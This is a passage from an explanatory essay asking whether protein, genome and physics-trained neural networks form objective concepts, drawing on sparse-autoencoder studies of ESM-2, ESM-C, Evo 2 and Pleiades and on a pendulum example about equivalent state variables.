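Simon and Zou studied the smallest version of ESM-2, which has eight million parameters and six layers, each with 320 activations per residue. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 10,240 features on each layer, then compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, including binding sites, short motifs and protein domains (stretches of a chain that fold as a unit).

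The comparison needs a measure that allows for differences in size, because a feature may activate on a few residues while the human label covers hundreds. Simon and Zou used a modified F1 score:

precision = active residues that carry the label ÷ all active residues

recall = labelled regions with at least one active residue ÷ all labelled regions

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

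One feature activates on two positions in the protein domain that defines tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Its precision is perfect on the 45 test examples. But the domain is hundreds of residues long, and the feature covers only 1.1% of the labelled residues, so the ordinary F1 would be about 0.02. Counting recall by region rather than by residue raises F1 to 1, because the feature activates somewhere in every example.

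Simon and Zou counted a match if F1 exceeded 0.5 in each of two separate sets of 25,000 proteins. As a control, they shuffled the values within each set of the network's weights and trained new autoencoders on the shuffled network.

| What they compared with Swiss-Prot | Matches in the best layer | Distinct concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 46 | 15 |
| Autoencoder features | 2,548 | 143 |
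| Autoencoder features, shuffled network | 0 | 0 |

The autoencoder has 32 times as many candidate features as there are neurons, so it would match more concepts even by luck. But luck cannot explain the 143 concepts, because the shuffled network had equally large dictionaries and matched none of them. Those dictionaries did contain hundreds of features for individual amino acids. The input already contains each amino acid's identity, and an autoencoder can recover it from a shuffled network. A feature for glycine is therefore no evidence that ESM-2 has learned anything, whereas features for binding sites and protein domains depend on training.

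Simon and Zou also tested whether the network uses some of its features. Three of them activate on the repeating glycines of collagen-like sequences. When the researchers strengthened one of these features at a single glycine, the network gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three places later. Features for glycine in general affected only the position the researchers had changed.

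However, a feature can match a biological term without representing everything the term covers. The tyrosine recombinase feature reliably indicates the presence of that protein domain, but it marks only two positions in it, while biologists use the term for the whole domain. The network may represent the whole domain through several features together, or it may have only the markers.

The human labels partly depend on the same patterns that the network learns. Curators often assign a protein domain by comparing a sequence with a statistical profile of known family members. When a feature matches such a label, two methods of finding conserved sequences have agreed. A match to a binding site found by laboratory experiment is better evidence for an objective concept, because the label doesn't come from comparing sequences.

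### More concepts in a larger network

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same F1 test to two sizes of ESM-2, with 8 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger one supplies the activations for ESMFold, a program that predicts protein shapes. They trained two designs of autoencoder on each network, all with dictionaries of 20,480 features, and looked for 476 Swiss-Prot concepts. Where the two designs gave different counts, the table shows both:

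| Type of concept | Concepts tested | Matched, 8 million parameters | Matched, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein domains | 256 | 50 or 72 | 193 or 195 |
| Regions | 55 | 10 or 13 | 19 or 20 |
| Motifs | 37 | 2 or 3 | 5 or 6 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 2 | 5 |
| All types, including others | 476 | 72 or 95 | 233 |

The larger network matches about half of the human concepts, compared with 15% to 20% for the smaller one. This fits the convergence argument, since a more capable learner should recover more of the structure in its subject. But most of the increase comes from protein domains, where coverage rises to about 76%, while coverage of motifs stays below 17%.

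Greater memory could also produce this pattern. Many protein domains define families, and a network with 375 times as many parameters can store the typical sequences of more families. MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* describes a separate study with a compatible result, in which features most often represented protein family and certain functions. A family is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, because knowing it shortens the description of its members. Whether it is an objective concept depends on whether other capable learners would divide proteins by ancestry, and we can't determine that from networks trained on the same evolutionary record.

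The counts depend heavily on the method. Simon and Zou found 143 concepts in the 8-million-parameter network, but Parsan and colleagues, using a longer list of concepts and a larger dictionary, found 72 or 95 in the same network. They also note that autoencoders can learn different features from the same data. The 243 concepts that had no match in the larger network may therefore be present in the network but missing from the dictionary.

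### Features without a label

Simon and Zou report that fewer than 20% of the features across layers match a concept labelled in Swiss-Prot. (The 2,548 matches in the best layer would be 25% of that layer's features, but some features may be counted more than once because they match several concepts.) An unlabelled feature may stand for a known concept that the database has not recorded, a finer division of a known concept, or a kind that biologists have never recognised. Only the last would be a machine-only concept in the full sense.

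The clearest examples come from gaps in the database. One feature activates on a single residue of the Nudix box, a short motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label. Simon and Zou looked up the exception in InterPro, which combines several protein databases, and found a Nudix motif listed there. They used another feature to find a missing label for peptidase S1, a protein domain that cuts other proteins. These activations had at first counted as errors and lowered the features' precision, so some of the apparent mismatch between network and database came from missing labels.

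Simon and Zou grouped features whose dictionary directions were similar. Of the groups without Swiss-Prot labels, the one they describe in most detail activates on glycosyltransferases, enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. One of its features activates on conserved residues around the place where the sugar-carrying molecule binds. For one bacterial protein, Swiss-Prot records binding sites for this molecule and for magnesium, and each site is next to a residue where the feature is active. A second protein is known to have the enzyme's activity but has no recorded binding sites, so Simon and Zou used the feature to suggest where those sites are.

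That suggestion still needs a laboratory test, and the confirmation of the Nudix and peptidase labels came from a database, InterPro. If the glycosyltransferase prediction is correct, it adds information about one protein, but biologists already have the concept of a sugar-binding site.

Finer divisions are also common. Simon and Zou found three features for the binding site of kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups. One activates on a helix and strand just before the loop where the reaction happens, and the others activate on different areas near the loop. Another group of features activates on beta barrels, in which the chain forms a closed tube. One feature matches the barrels of a particular family of bacterial receptors almost perfectly, with an F1 of 0.998, while two others score 0.793 and 0.611 because they also activate on other beta barrels. The network has features for both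 beta barrels in general and this specific family, much as a biologist would classify them.

Setlur and colleagues found four features in ESM-2 that share one InterPro label, "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain". One activates at the two ends of a region rich in helices, another in the middle of that region, a third on the connecting stretches and a fourth on the next set of helices. In proteins that activated more than one of these features, about 81% of the comparisons showed no overlap.

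Such divisions suggest that the human label is coarse, but they don't establish a single correct replacement. The researcher chooses the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, and a larger dictionary can split one pattern into several features. Four features for a protein domain may therefore reflect the autoencoder's settings as much as four natural parts. The evidence that the parts are objective would be stronger if they reappeared at different dictionary sizes, or if evolution had moved them between proteins separately.

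### Evidence needed for a new kind

To count as a new kind, a feature would need to activate consistently on proteins that no existing concept groups together, and changing it must alter the network's predictions. Experiments must then show that the residues it picks out have something in common in real proteins. None of the features described so far meets all these conditions.

Lindsey's *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself* illustrates how easily a gap in labelling can look like a discovery. An automated research platform ran the experiments and drafted the report under the authors' review. It studied whole proteins instead of autoencoder features. It compared the ESM-2 activations of about 600 proteins of unknown function, from viruses that infect bacteria, with those of known proteins. About 90 had activations far from those of every protein with a known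 function and formed 31 small clusters, as undiscovered families might.

However, a search of all known sequences found a near-identical match for 94% of the 600 proteins, and only 32 had no relative. Only seven of those 32 were also among the 90 unusual proteins, and about five would be expected by chance. Predicted structures for the 32 showed no new folds, although 22 of them folded only weakly or gave no confident structure.

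The activations were therefore a poor guide to new sequences. But Lindsey reports that 82% of the matching entries were uncharacterised. A perfect match to "Uncharacterized protein 214" shows that someone has sequenced the protein before, but biologists may still not know what kind of protein it is. Some of these proteins could still belong to an unrecognised functional kind, which a search for similar sequences would not reveal.

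Laboratory evidence so far concerns features that already have names. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* matched features to labels such as "ATP binding site" and examined experiments that measure the effects of many mutations on a protein. Proteins lost more function in the laboratory when a mutation switched off a named feature at more positions. The autoencoder and its labels did not use the experimental results, so this is independent evidence that such features track something relevant to the protein's function. A similar study of unlabelled features could show which ones are worth investigating.

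Lu and colleagues report a related case from a language model that reads ESM-C's activations and answers questions in English. When it named the function of the human protein TMEM68, it gave more attention to one histidine than to any of the other 323 residues. Experiments published in 2023 had shown that the protein stops working without that histidine. Lu and colleagues had excluded the protein and its close relatives from the training on functions and functional residues, though a later stage included a cow version with only general labels. They say this isn't a discovery, because comparison with related enzymes would point to the same residue. Across 369 enzymes, the model's attention identified known functional sites only about as well as a simple measure of how deeply each residue is buried.

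### What it takes to name every feature

In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use an autoencoder to turn 2,560 activations from ESM-C's sixtieth layer into 16,384 features, of which exactly 64 are active at each residue. Several copies of the language model GPT-5 then described every feature and sorted the features into 14 categories. The largest categories are structural motifs, with 3,096 features, and ligand-binding sites, where other molecules attach, with 2,984.

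Biohub's *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas* presents these as "16,384 features that organize protein biology across every level of complexity". The number is a setting of the autoencoder, not a count of the concepts in ESM-C, and Biohub has also released a dictionary of 131,072 features for the same network. Biohub's technical documentation, *ESMC SAE Overview*, says only that each feature "may represent" a specific biological property.

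The figures of under 20% for Swiss-Prot and 100% for GPT-5 come from different networks and, more importantly, measure different things. The Swiss-Prot figure is the share of features that match existing database labels closely enough to pass a threshold. It is lower if the database is incomplete, the features are finer than the labels, or the threshold is strict. The GPT-5 figure is the share of features that have a description. A language model that writes something about every feature will reach 100% even if the descriptions are wrong.

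Simon and Zou checked descriptions of 1,200 of their ESM-2 features with the same kind of prediction test that Cunningham and colleagues used. For each feature, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the database entries of about 40 proteins, along with the strength and location of the feature's activity. Claude's predictions of the features' activity in other proteins had a median correlation of 0.72 with the true values. Claude's descriptions worked about as well for features that matched Swiss-Prot poorly as for those that matched it well, so descriptions can be useful for features without labels.

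Even this test favours familiar concepts. Claude also had the proteins' database entries when it made its predictions, so if a description named a protein family, Claude could succeed by recognising the family's members. It had to predict only how active the feature would be in a whole protein, not which residues would activate it. A feature for two unusual residues found only in one family could therefore receive a high score with the family's name as its description.

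Hu and colleagues tested the features themselves, separately from their descriptions. They predicted the reactions that 974 microbial enzymes carry out, using the standard Enzyme Commission system, which divides enzymes into seven broad classes and many subclasses. A simple classifier given only a list of each protein's 64 most active features chose the right subclass 79% of the time. A standard search for similar sequences was right 80% of the time.

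In a harder test, Hu and colleagues removed a whole subclass of enzymes from the training data and tried to predict the broad class of its members. Predictions from the features were correct 48% of the time, compared with 27% for short stretches of sequence and 14% for guessing. They were correct for 68% of hydrolases, which break bonds using water, but only 23% of isomerases, which rearrange a molecule. Hu and colleagues point out that isomerases are defined by the type of chemical change and share no particular catalytic machinery. The chemical and evolutionary groupings of enzymes may both be objective but based on different properties.

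These predictions did not use GPT-5's descriptions, so the results do not show that the descriptions are right. The descriptions cannot show that all 16,384 features are human concepts, because GPT-5 learned from human writing and asking it to describe a set of proteins encourages an answer based on the closest familiar idea. Setlur and colleagues add that such descriptions depend on what scientists have already published about the proteins.

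A language model can still describe a concept that has no name by combining familiar terms, as a biologist might write "a glycine three places before a buried metal site". It could therefore help reveal a machine-only concept that people can express in existing words. For a concept they can't express that way, the best clue would be a feature that activates consistently but whose descriptions keep predicting its activity poorly. One of Simon and Zou's features partly fits this pattern. It activates on the hexapeptide beta helix, a structure found in proteins with many different functions, and Claude's description predicted its activity less well. But this structure has a name, so poor descriptions alone don't prove that a feature represents a new kind.

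### Reading features by shape

Setlur and colleagues tried to avoid the limits of databases and written descriptions by using geometry. For each residue, they calculated 44 numbers from the predicted structure of the surrounding 21 residues, including how sharply the chain bends and twists, how many other residues are nearby, and a rough summary of the amino acids. They then trained a separate classifier for each feature to predict from these numbers where the feature would be active.

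At the middle layer Setlur and colleagues tested, geometry predicted the activity of 93% of features better than it predicted randomly shuffled activity. InterPro labels did so for 61%. This is an easy test to pass, but they also measured the quality of the predictions using PR-AUC, a score that runs from about 0.01 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. Among the features with a significant link to geometry, only 18% scored above 0.3 and 6% above 0.6.

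The share of features with a "label" therefore depends mostly on the standard for a label:

| Study and method | Network | Standard | Features that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Zou, Swiss-Prot | ESM-2, 8 million parameters | F1 above 0.5 | Under 20% |
| Setlur and colleagues, InterPro | ESM-2, 8 million parameters | Better than shuffled activity | 42–68%, depending on layer |
| Setlur and colleagues, geometry | ESM-2, 8 million parameters | Better than shuffled activity | 84–94%, depending on layer |
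| GPT-5 descriptions, as Hu and colleagues report them | ESM-C, 6 billion parameters | A description exists | 100% |

Some of the features that geometry predicts have no matching label in InterPro. The best predictor of one such feature is the average distance along the chain between residues that are close together in space. ESM-2 predicted steadily fewer contacts between residues a moderate distance apart in the chain as Setlur and colleagues removed more of this feature. Biologists already use a closely related measure of folded proteins, called contact order, so the missing label does not mean that the concept is unique to machines.

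Geometry also predicts feature activity in some proteins that have no annotations. Setlur and colleagues trained their classifiers on Swiss-Prot proteins, then applied them to 50,000 protein families known only from environmental DNA. In the last layer, 16% of the families had at least one feature whose activity the classifiers predicted with a PR-AUC above 0.5. These patterns of shape therefore extend beyond the proteins that experts have studied most.

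People still chose the 44 measurements, and a feature that depends on something they didn't measure will get a low score. The shapes came mainly from AlphaFold, a program trained on related sequences, so its results could match ESM-2's because both use similar evolutionary patterns. Setlur and colleagues acknowledge this possible circularity and checked a few cases against experimentally determined structures.

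Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, take the opposite approach and build the human ontology into the autoencoder. They reserve part of the dictionary for concepts that biologists have already defined and leave the rest for unknown ones. Training then minimises three things together:

reconstruction error + λ₁ × errors in predicting human labels + λ₂ × violations of rules between concepts

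The rules come from an expert ontology and state, for instance, that one function is a special case of another. They make the features easier to interpret and to use for designing proteins. But the features can no longer be used to test for convergence, because the human concepts would appear in the dictionary even if the network did not organise proteins that way.

During development, Liu and colleagues found that the autoencoder relied more on the unreserved features to rebuild the network's activations. They attribute this to unreserved features that mix several concepts, but it could also mean that the human categories are a less efficient summary of what the network has learned. They added a rule that raises a reserved feature to at least the average strength of the active unreserved ones whenever its concept is predicted to be present. Removing the rule and measuring how much of the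 reconstruction depends on the unreserved features would give a rough estimate of what the human categories leave out.

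## Genomes: gene structure found without labels

Software has already found the genes in DNA and translated them into the sequences that protein networks train on, so these networks never have to find a gene. A network trained on genomes starts with the DNA, so it can help show whether DNA itself makes the gene and its parts worth representing.

The main example is Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and partners including NVIDIA and Stanford University. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues described it in a February 2025 preprint, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026 (AZoLifeSciences, *Evo 2 AI Model Learns Patterns Across DNA of Life*, 2026).

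### Predicting the next letter

Biologists write DNA as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Within a gene for a protein, the cell reads the letters in threes, called codons, and each codon stands for an amino acid or for "stop". In eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, most of these genes alternate between exons, which the cell keeps, and introns, which it cuts out before making the protein.

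Evo 2 reads DNA in one direction and gives each possible next letter a probability. Training minimises a weighted average of

−log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the letter that really comes next. Giving all four letters equal probability costs 2 bits. Letters in repetitive DNA count only a tenth as much as others. Knowing about genes should help with this task, because changing the third letter of a codon often leaves the amino acid the same, so the third letters vary more than the first two.

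The two main versions have 7 billion and 40 billion parameters. The larger one trained on 9.3 trillion letters and can process a million at once. Both consist mostly of convolutions, which combine nearby positions, with some of the attention layers that transformers use.

### What the designers put in and left out

The training collection, OpenGenome2, holds about 8.8 trillion letters from bacteria, archaea, eukaryotes and phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The designers didn't sample it evenly. Training on raw eukaryotic genomes, which are mostly non-coding, had given poor results, so in the first and much longer phase they concentrated on the DNA around genes:

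| Type of DNA | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches around eukaryotic genes | 35% | 5% |
| Transcripts of eukaryotic protein genes | 18% | 9% |
| DNA collected from environments such as seawater and animal guts | 24% | 5% |
| Bacteria, archaea and plasmids | 18% | 24% |
| Phages | 3% | 2% |
| Whole eukaryotic genomes | 0% | 54% |

Evo 2's training data reflected some human biological concepts, although Brixi and colleagues say that the model learned without explicit biological labels. Some of the data were transcripts, the copies of genes that remain after the cell removes the introns, so choosing them relied on the human concept of a gene. In half of the transcript data, a special symbol joined the exons, each with 32 letters of surrounding DNA. In the second phase of training, the designers inserted tags that spelled out an organism's lineage, from domain down to species.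 Evo 2 did not have to predict the symbols or tags, but it could use them to predict the letters that followed.

Evo 2's designers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, including all human viruses, out of its training data for safety reasons. Evo 2 predicts the DNA of these viruses badly, and its probabilities don't correlate with laboratory measurements of how mutations affect their proteins. If researchers found no concept of a human virus in Evo 2, the absence would reflect this exclusion and would not be evidence about viruses themselves.

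### Codons, introns and protein shapes

Before looking inside the network, Brixi and colleagues changed single letters near the start of genes from 36 species and measured how much each change lowered the probability Evo 2 assigned to the sequence. Changes to the start codon had a large effect. After the start codon, the effect followed a repeating three-letter pattern, in which changes to the third letter of each codon mattered least.

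Most organisms use the codons TAA, TAG and TGA as stops, but some ciliates, which are single-celled organisms, stop only at TGA. Evo 2's predictions reflected this difference, provided it had 4,000 to 8,000 letters of context, so it can't be treating all three codons as stops in every organism. The codon is a strong candidate for an objective concept because cells read genes three letters at a time, and Evo 2 recovered it from the sequence.

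To study the smaller network's internals, Brixi and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 26. It turns 4,096 activations into 32,768 features, of which about 64 are active at each DNA letter. For each biological concept, they looked for features that were more active where the concept applied. This method can find features that match a known concept, but it doesn't show what share of all features match one, which was the harder question for the protein networks.

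Four features correspond to coding sequence, introns, the start of an exon and the last letter of an exon. The coding feature is active in both human and bacterial genes, although bacterial genes rarely have introns. That is better evidence of a general concept of coding sequence than a match in one species would be.

The exon boundaries are a less independent discovery, because the training data contained symbols joining exons. A comparison network trained without those joined transcripts or the extra DNA around genes gives a rough idea of how much they mattered. It scored 0.791 at recognising mutations that disrupt intron removal, compared with 0.826 for Evo 2. This is a ranking score like the one for the Go terms, so guessing gives 0.5. The comparison network kept most of the ability, but it was also trained on ordinary transcripts, which have their introns removed.

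Brixi and colleagues also used the four features to mark exons and introns in a woolly mammoth gene. Evo 2's training data included no mammoth DNA, but this is a mild test of whether the features generalise, because the data did include the African elephant's genome and the exon positions used to check the result also came from the elephant.

Two more features correspond to protein structures. One is most active in DNA that codes for helices and the other in DNA that codes for sheets, in which stretches of the chain lie side by side. Brixi and colleagues picked them by comparing every feature with predicted structures for the proteins of the bacterium *E. coli*. Evo 2 had no protein structures to learn from, and its input does not mark where codons begin and end. Protein networks also have features related to helices, despite a different architecture and a different alphabet, so a shared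 inductive bias is less likely to explain this agreement than it is to explain the agreement between two Go programs. But both kinds of network learned from the products of the same evolution. Helices also favour certain amino acids, so the helix feature may respond to a mixture of codons that usually accompanies a helix.

Another feature, from an autoencoder trained only on eukaryotic DNA, responds more to frameshifts and premature stop codons than to mutations that swap one codon for another. A frameshift, such as the deletion of one letter from a gene, moves the boundaries of all the later codons, so the cell reads the wrong amino acids from there on. The letters after the deletion are the same as before, so the feature must depend on how they divide into codons.

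### A feature for viral DNA

Some phages insert their DNA into a bacterium's genome, where the bacterium copies it along with its own. Biologists call the inserted DNA a prophage. Brixi and colleagues compared feature activity in prophages and the surrounding DNA across 100 randomly chosen genomes and selected the feature with the largest difference, number 19746. In *E. coli* it is active on known prophages, including a degraded one.

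It is also active in a CRISPR array, part of a bacterial defence system. The array contains short pieces of DNA called spacers, many of them copied from phages that attacked the bacterium's ancestors. Between the spacers, one sequence occurs again and again, known as the direct repeat. The feature's activity on spacers could mean that Evo 2 had memorised phage sequences and recognised fragments of them. To find out, Brixi and colleagues scrambled different parts of one array:

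| Direct repeats | Spacers | Activity of the feature on spacers |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Natural | Present |
| Natural | Each scrambled separately | Present, in the same pattern |
| The same scrambled sequence each time | Natural | Missing on the first two spacers |
| A different scrambled sequence each time | Natural | Usual pattern lost |

Memorised phage strings can't explain why the feature still responds when the spacers are scrambled, because scrambling destroys any such string. The feature depends on the arrangement of the sequence. If an unfamiliar sequence replaces the natural repeat, the feature stays inactive until that sequence has occurred a few times. The pattern disappears when nothing repeats, even though the spacers still contain their original DNA.

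Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates CRISPR spacers with phages. But the feature is also active on scrambled spacers, which come from no virus. So in the CRISPR array, the feature marks a place where viral DNA would normally be, rather than viral DNA itself. It might also represent something broader, such as DNA that arrived from outside the genome. Some of its strongest activity outside labelled prophages is near genes for integrases and invertases, enzymes that insert or flip stretches of DNA. These regions may be prophages that the labelling software missed, or the feature may represent mobile DNA in general.

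The experiment also used only one array and did not scramble any prophages, so Evo 2 may still recognise prophages partly by memorised sequences. Evo 2 also had some help with viruses, because each phage sequence in the second phase of training began with a lineage tag, and the autoencoder used a version of the network from that phase. Prophages inside bacterial genomes, however, had no tags of their own.

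*LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, tested the feature on other genomes. The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. It scored 0.636 on average, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and a classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680. The feature is therefore a useful but uneven match for the biologists' concept, and Evo 2 holds information about prophages that the feature misses.

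Nobody has shown that Evo 2 relies on the feature when it predicts DNA. Goodfire, a company that develops methods for interpreting neural networks, worked with the Arc Institute on these features. It described its experiments in using them to steer DNA generation as early-stage.

### The tree of life in the activations

Biologists arrange species in a tree by common descent. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) compares this tree with the arrangement of species in Evo 2's activations. The study sampled random stretches of 4,000 letters from the genomes of more than 2,400 bacterial species, covering about 5% of each genome. It averaged the layer 24 activations over the second half of each stretch to give each species a single position in activation space. Random sampling avoids comparing the same gene across species, since similar sequences would automatically produce similar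 activations.

The distance between two species in the tree is the total length of the branches that connect them, which reflects mutations in 120 genes. Goodfire trained a projection from the activations onto ten directions so that the angles between species would match these distances. The correlation between the angles and the distances was 0.98, and the ten directions contained about 70% of the variation between species.

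Because the projection was fitted to the tree, the more informative result is the correlation of about 0.9 on branches left out of the fitting. Evo 2 may still have trained on those species, though. Goodfire does not say whether its version of the network was trained with the lineage tags. If it was, Evo 2 may have learned part of the tree from people.

Differences in genome style could also explain the result, without involving descent. Genomes differ, for instance, in how often they contain G and C and in which of several equivalent codons they use most. Related species tend to have similar styles, and Evo 2 can use the style of one stretch to predict the next. Goodfire found that the frequencies of combinations of up to four letters were enough to predict positions in the ten-dimensional space with a correlation of about 0.9. A network that only tracked these frequencies could therefore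 produce much of the same geometry.

Genome style comes close to being a natural latent in Wentworth and Lorell's sense. Almost any long stretch of a genome reveals it, and it accounts for much of what distant stretches have in common. Their theorem would then lead us to expect it in any learner that predicts DNA well. But the theorem would apply to the style, not to common descent, which is the historical cause of the similarity. To show that a network represents descent, researchers would need cases where style and descent don't match, such as distant relatives whose genomes have drifted towards the same style. They could also fit the same projection directly to the letter frequencies and see how much worse it does on the branches left out.

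*Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* reports that existing protein language models predict hidden amino acids well but consistently fail to recover evolutionary trees. A network trained on 3,000 trees did better. Evo 2 is a different kind of network, but the finding shows that a model can predict sequences well without learning a usable concept of descent.

### Comparison with simpler methods

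A similar doubt applies to Evo 2's best-known ability, which is telling harmful mutations from harmless ones without training on labelled examples. It judges a mutation by how much less probable the sequence becomes. PhyloP, a much older method, lines up the genomes of 100 vertebrates and measures how little each position has changed. Brixi and colleagues tested both on human mutations that experts had classified, using the same ranking score as before:

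| Mutations | Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | PhyloP |
|---|---|---|
| Single letters, coding DNA | 0.841 | 0.857 |
| Single letters, non-coding DNA | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Other changes, coding DNA | 0.914 | 0.781 |
| Other changes, non-coding DNA | 0.971 | 0.926 |

The preprint's text ranks Evo 2 fourth on single-letter changes in coding DNA, but the preprint's full results show five other methods scoring higher, led by AlphaMissense at 0.958. Evo 2's clearest advantage over PhyloP is on insertions, deletions and other longer changes. Much of its success on single-letter changes could come from detecting which positions evolution has preserved. That is real information about the genome, but biologists can already compute it directly, and a model can learn it without a concept such as an exon.

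An independent check on a single gene was less favourable. *Beyond the Black Box* scored mutations in ACVRL1, a gene involved in a blood-vessel disorder. On the 39 mutations that all the methods could score, the smaller Evo 2 reached 0.708 and AlphaMissense 0.935. Both figures are imprecise because that set included only 11 harmless mutations.

Other criticism mostly concerns smaller and older genome networks. *BEND* (2023), a benchmark of biological tasks, found that these networks did not consistently beat methods trained directly on labelled examples. *Improving Genomic Models via Task-Specific Self-Pretraining* (2025) reports later work in which networks starting from random weights could match or beat pretrained ones, for example at recognising enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity. *Pruning DNA Sequence* (2026) cites a similar, more recent finding. The value of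 pretraining was still unsettled in June 2026, when Karpinsky, Mozziconacci and Delcey set out to measure what it contributes in *DNA Language Models* (2026).

In such comparisons, both networks then train on labelled examples. If they perform equally well, pretraining added little for that task, but the pretrained network may still have learned about genes. Evo 2's mutation tests involved no labelled training, so this criticism does not apply to them. It is relevant to the autoencoder study, because Brixi and colleagues describe no control like the shuffled network in the protein study. Some of the features might therefore not depend on training.

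Two of the networks tested in *BEND* also bear on convergence, because they learned different features of the genome even though both were trained to fill in hidden DNA. *BEND* suggests that the difference comes from their training data and from how each network divides DNA into units. If such choices decide which features a network learns, a concept found only in Evo 2 may reflect its designers' choices as much as the genome.

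### A marker for Alzheimer's disease

Biologists already had all the concepts above. In Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, researchers tried to learn something new from Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter network built by the company Prima Mente. Pleiades was trained on human DNA, including the fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Its input also includes data on methylation, a chemical mark on DNA that helps control genes.

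Prima Mente trained a classifier on Pleiades' activations to detect Alzheimer's from the blood samples of 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease. Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades' last layer and estimated how much each feature influenced the classifier's predictions. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work on Alzheimer's had concentrated on it. Unlike the features in Evo 2, this discovery depended on human labels, because the classifier was trained on diagnoses.

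To test the idea without Pleiades, they calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome. They kept the 11 of these 2,478 measurements that proved useful most consistently, and put them into a simple formula. On a separate group of 25 people, the ranking scores were:

| Information used | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
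| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than chance, but the intervals overlap so much that its advantage over methylation is uncertain. The final formula did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease, scoring 0.51, which suggests that it does not simply detect brain damage of any kind. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect the disease or only a difference in how the data were collected.

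Cancer researchers already use fragment length, which is the number of letters in a fragment, so Pleiades had little to discover about length itself. People gained the hypothesis that this familiar quantity carries information about Alzheimer's. Under the broad definition in the grandmaster study, a new use of a familiar idea could still count as machine knowledge. The hypothesis was also far easier to pass on than AlphaZero's concepts, since the researchers could state it in a sentence and test it with a short formula.

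The biotechnology news outlet GEN reports that Pleiades has an 89% success rate in detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, in an article that draws on an interview with a Prima Mente co-founder. That figure is for the full network, so it doesn't confirm the role of fragment length. Goodfire presents Prima Mente as a customer, and both companies have an interest in the result. Goodfire says tests on larger groups are under way, but no outside group appears to have published a check of the result as of October 2026.

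## Physics: simulated motion and simulated matter

Physicists who train networks on simulations know the exact equations that produced the data and can check the networks' concepts against them, whereas researchers who study protein and genome networks have to use annotations that may be wrong or incomplete. But a simulation of planets contains masses, velocities and forces because its programmer used those variables. If a network trained on the simulation then forms a concept of force, it may only have recovered a variable that the programmer put there.

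### What a simulator can show

The value of such a result depends on how much the network had to infer, which was very little in one experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026). The networks learned to predict the next state of a simulated turbulent gas from its density, pressure and velocity at every point. A linear probe then predicted the gas's internal energy from one network's activations. Internò and colleagues expressed the probe's result using symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The search returned E ≈ 1.48P, where P is the pressure, and the true constant for this gas is 1.5. But pressure was one of the inputs, so the network only had to preserve a quantity that people had already given it.

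Recovering a variable such as force is more informative when the network's input is only positions or raw video. Force is not in that input, so a network that forms a variable for it does so because the variable helps predict the motion.

Simulated orbits can show whether a learner in a Newtonian world would form the same concepts Newton did, which is the question that matters for ontologies. They can't show that real planets obey Newton's laws, because simulated planets follow whatever equations were programmed. Astronomers established that real planets obey these laws by observing them.

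### One pendulum, many descriptions

Accurate prediction does not answer that question, because many sets of variables can predict the same motion equally well. Physicists usually describe a swinging pendulum by its angle θ and the speed ω at which the angle changes. Without friction, these change according to

dθ/dt = ω

dω/dt = −k sin θ

where k depends on gravity and the pendulum's length. Now suppose a network stores two other numbers:

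u = θ + ω

v = θ − ω

If the angle is 0.2 radians and the speed is 0.1 radians per second, then u is 0.3 and v is 0.1. Nothing has been lost, since half the sum of u and v gives back the angle and half their difference gives back the speed. The new variables also have their own laws of motion:

du/dt = (u − v)/2 − k sin((u + v)/2)

dv/dt = (u − v)/2 + k sin((u + v)/2)

These equations predict the same swings as the first pair. So do the equations for any invertible mixture of the variables, meaning one from which the original variables can be recovered. This is a small example of the problem Wentworth and Lorell took from Quine, in which two models make all the same predictions but differ internally.

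People have reasons to prefer θ and ω. The equations for θ and ω are shorter, and a still photograph shows the angle but neither u nor v. The mixture also depends on the unit of time, because the same speed is 6 per minute and u becomes 6.2. But these advantages don't help a network that only has to predict the next position.

Linear probes also recover variables better from some mixtures than from others. A linear probe would find both the angle θ and the speed ω in a network that stores u and v, since each is a simple sum or difference of u and v. If the network stored θ and ω + θ³ instead, the probe would find θ but could only approximate ω.

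The number of variables is more stable than the choice of variables. The pendulum's two state variables can be replaced by any continuous invertible mixture of them, but two numbers are always needed. The task of predicting video does not favour the variables in a physics textbook over such mixtures. This helps to explain a result from Chen, Huang and colleagues in *Automated Discovery of Fundamental Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2022). Their network, trained on videos of moving systems, found about the right number of state variables, but people could not always recognise what the variables were.

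### From Earth-based angles to Sun-centred ones

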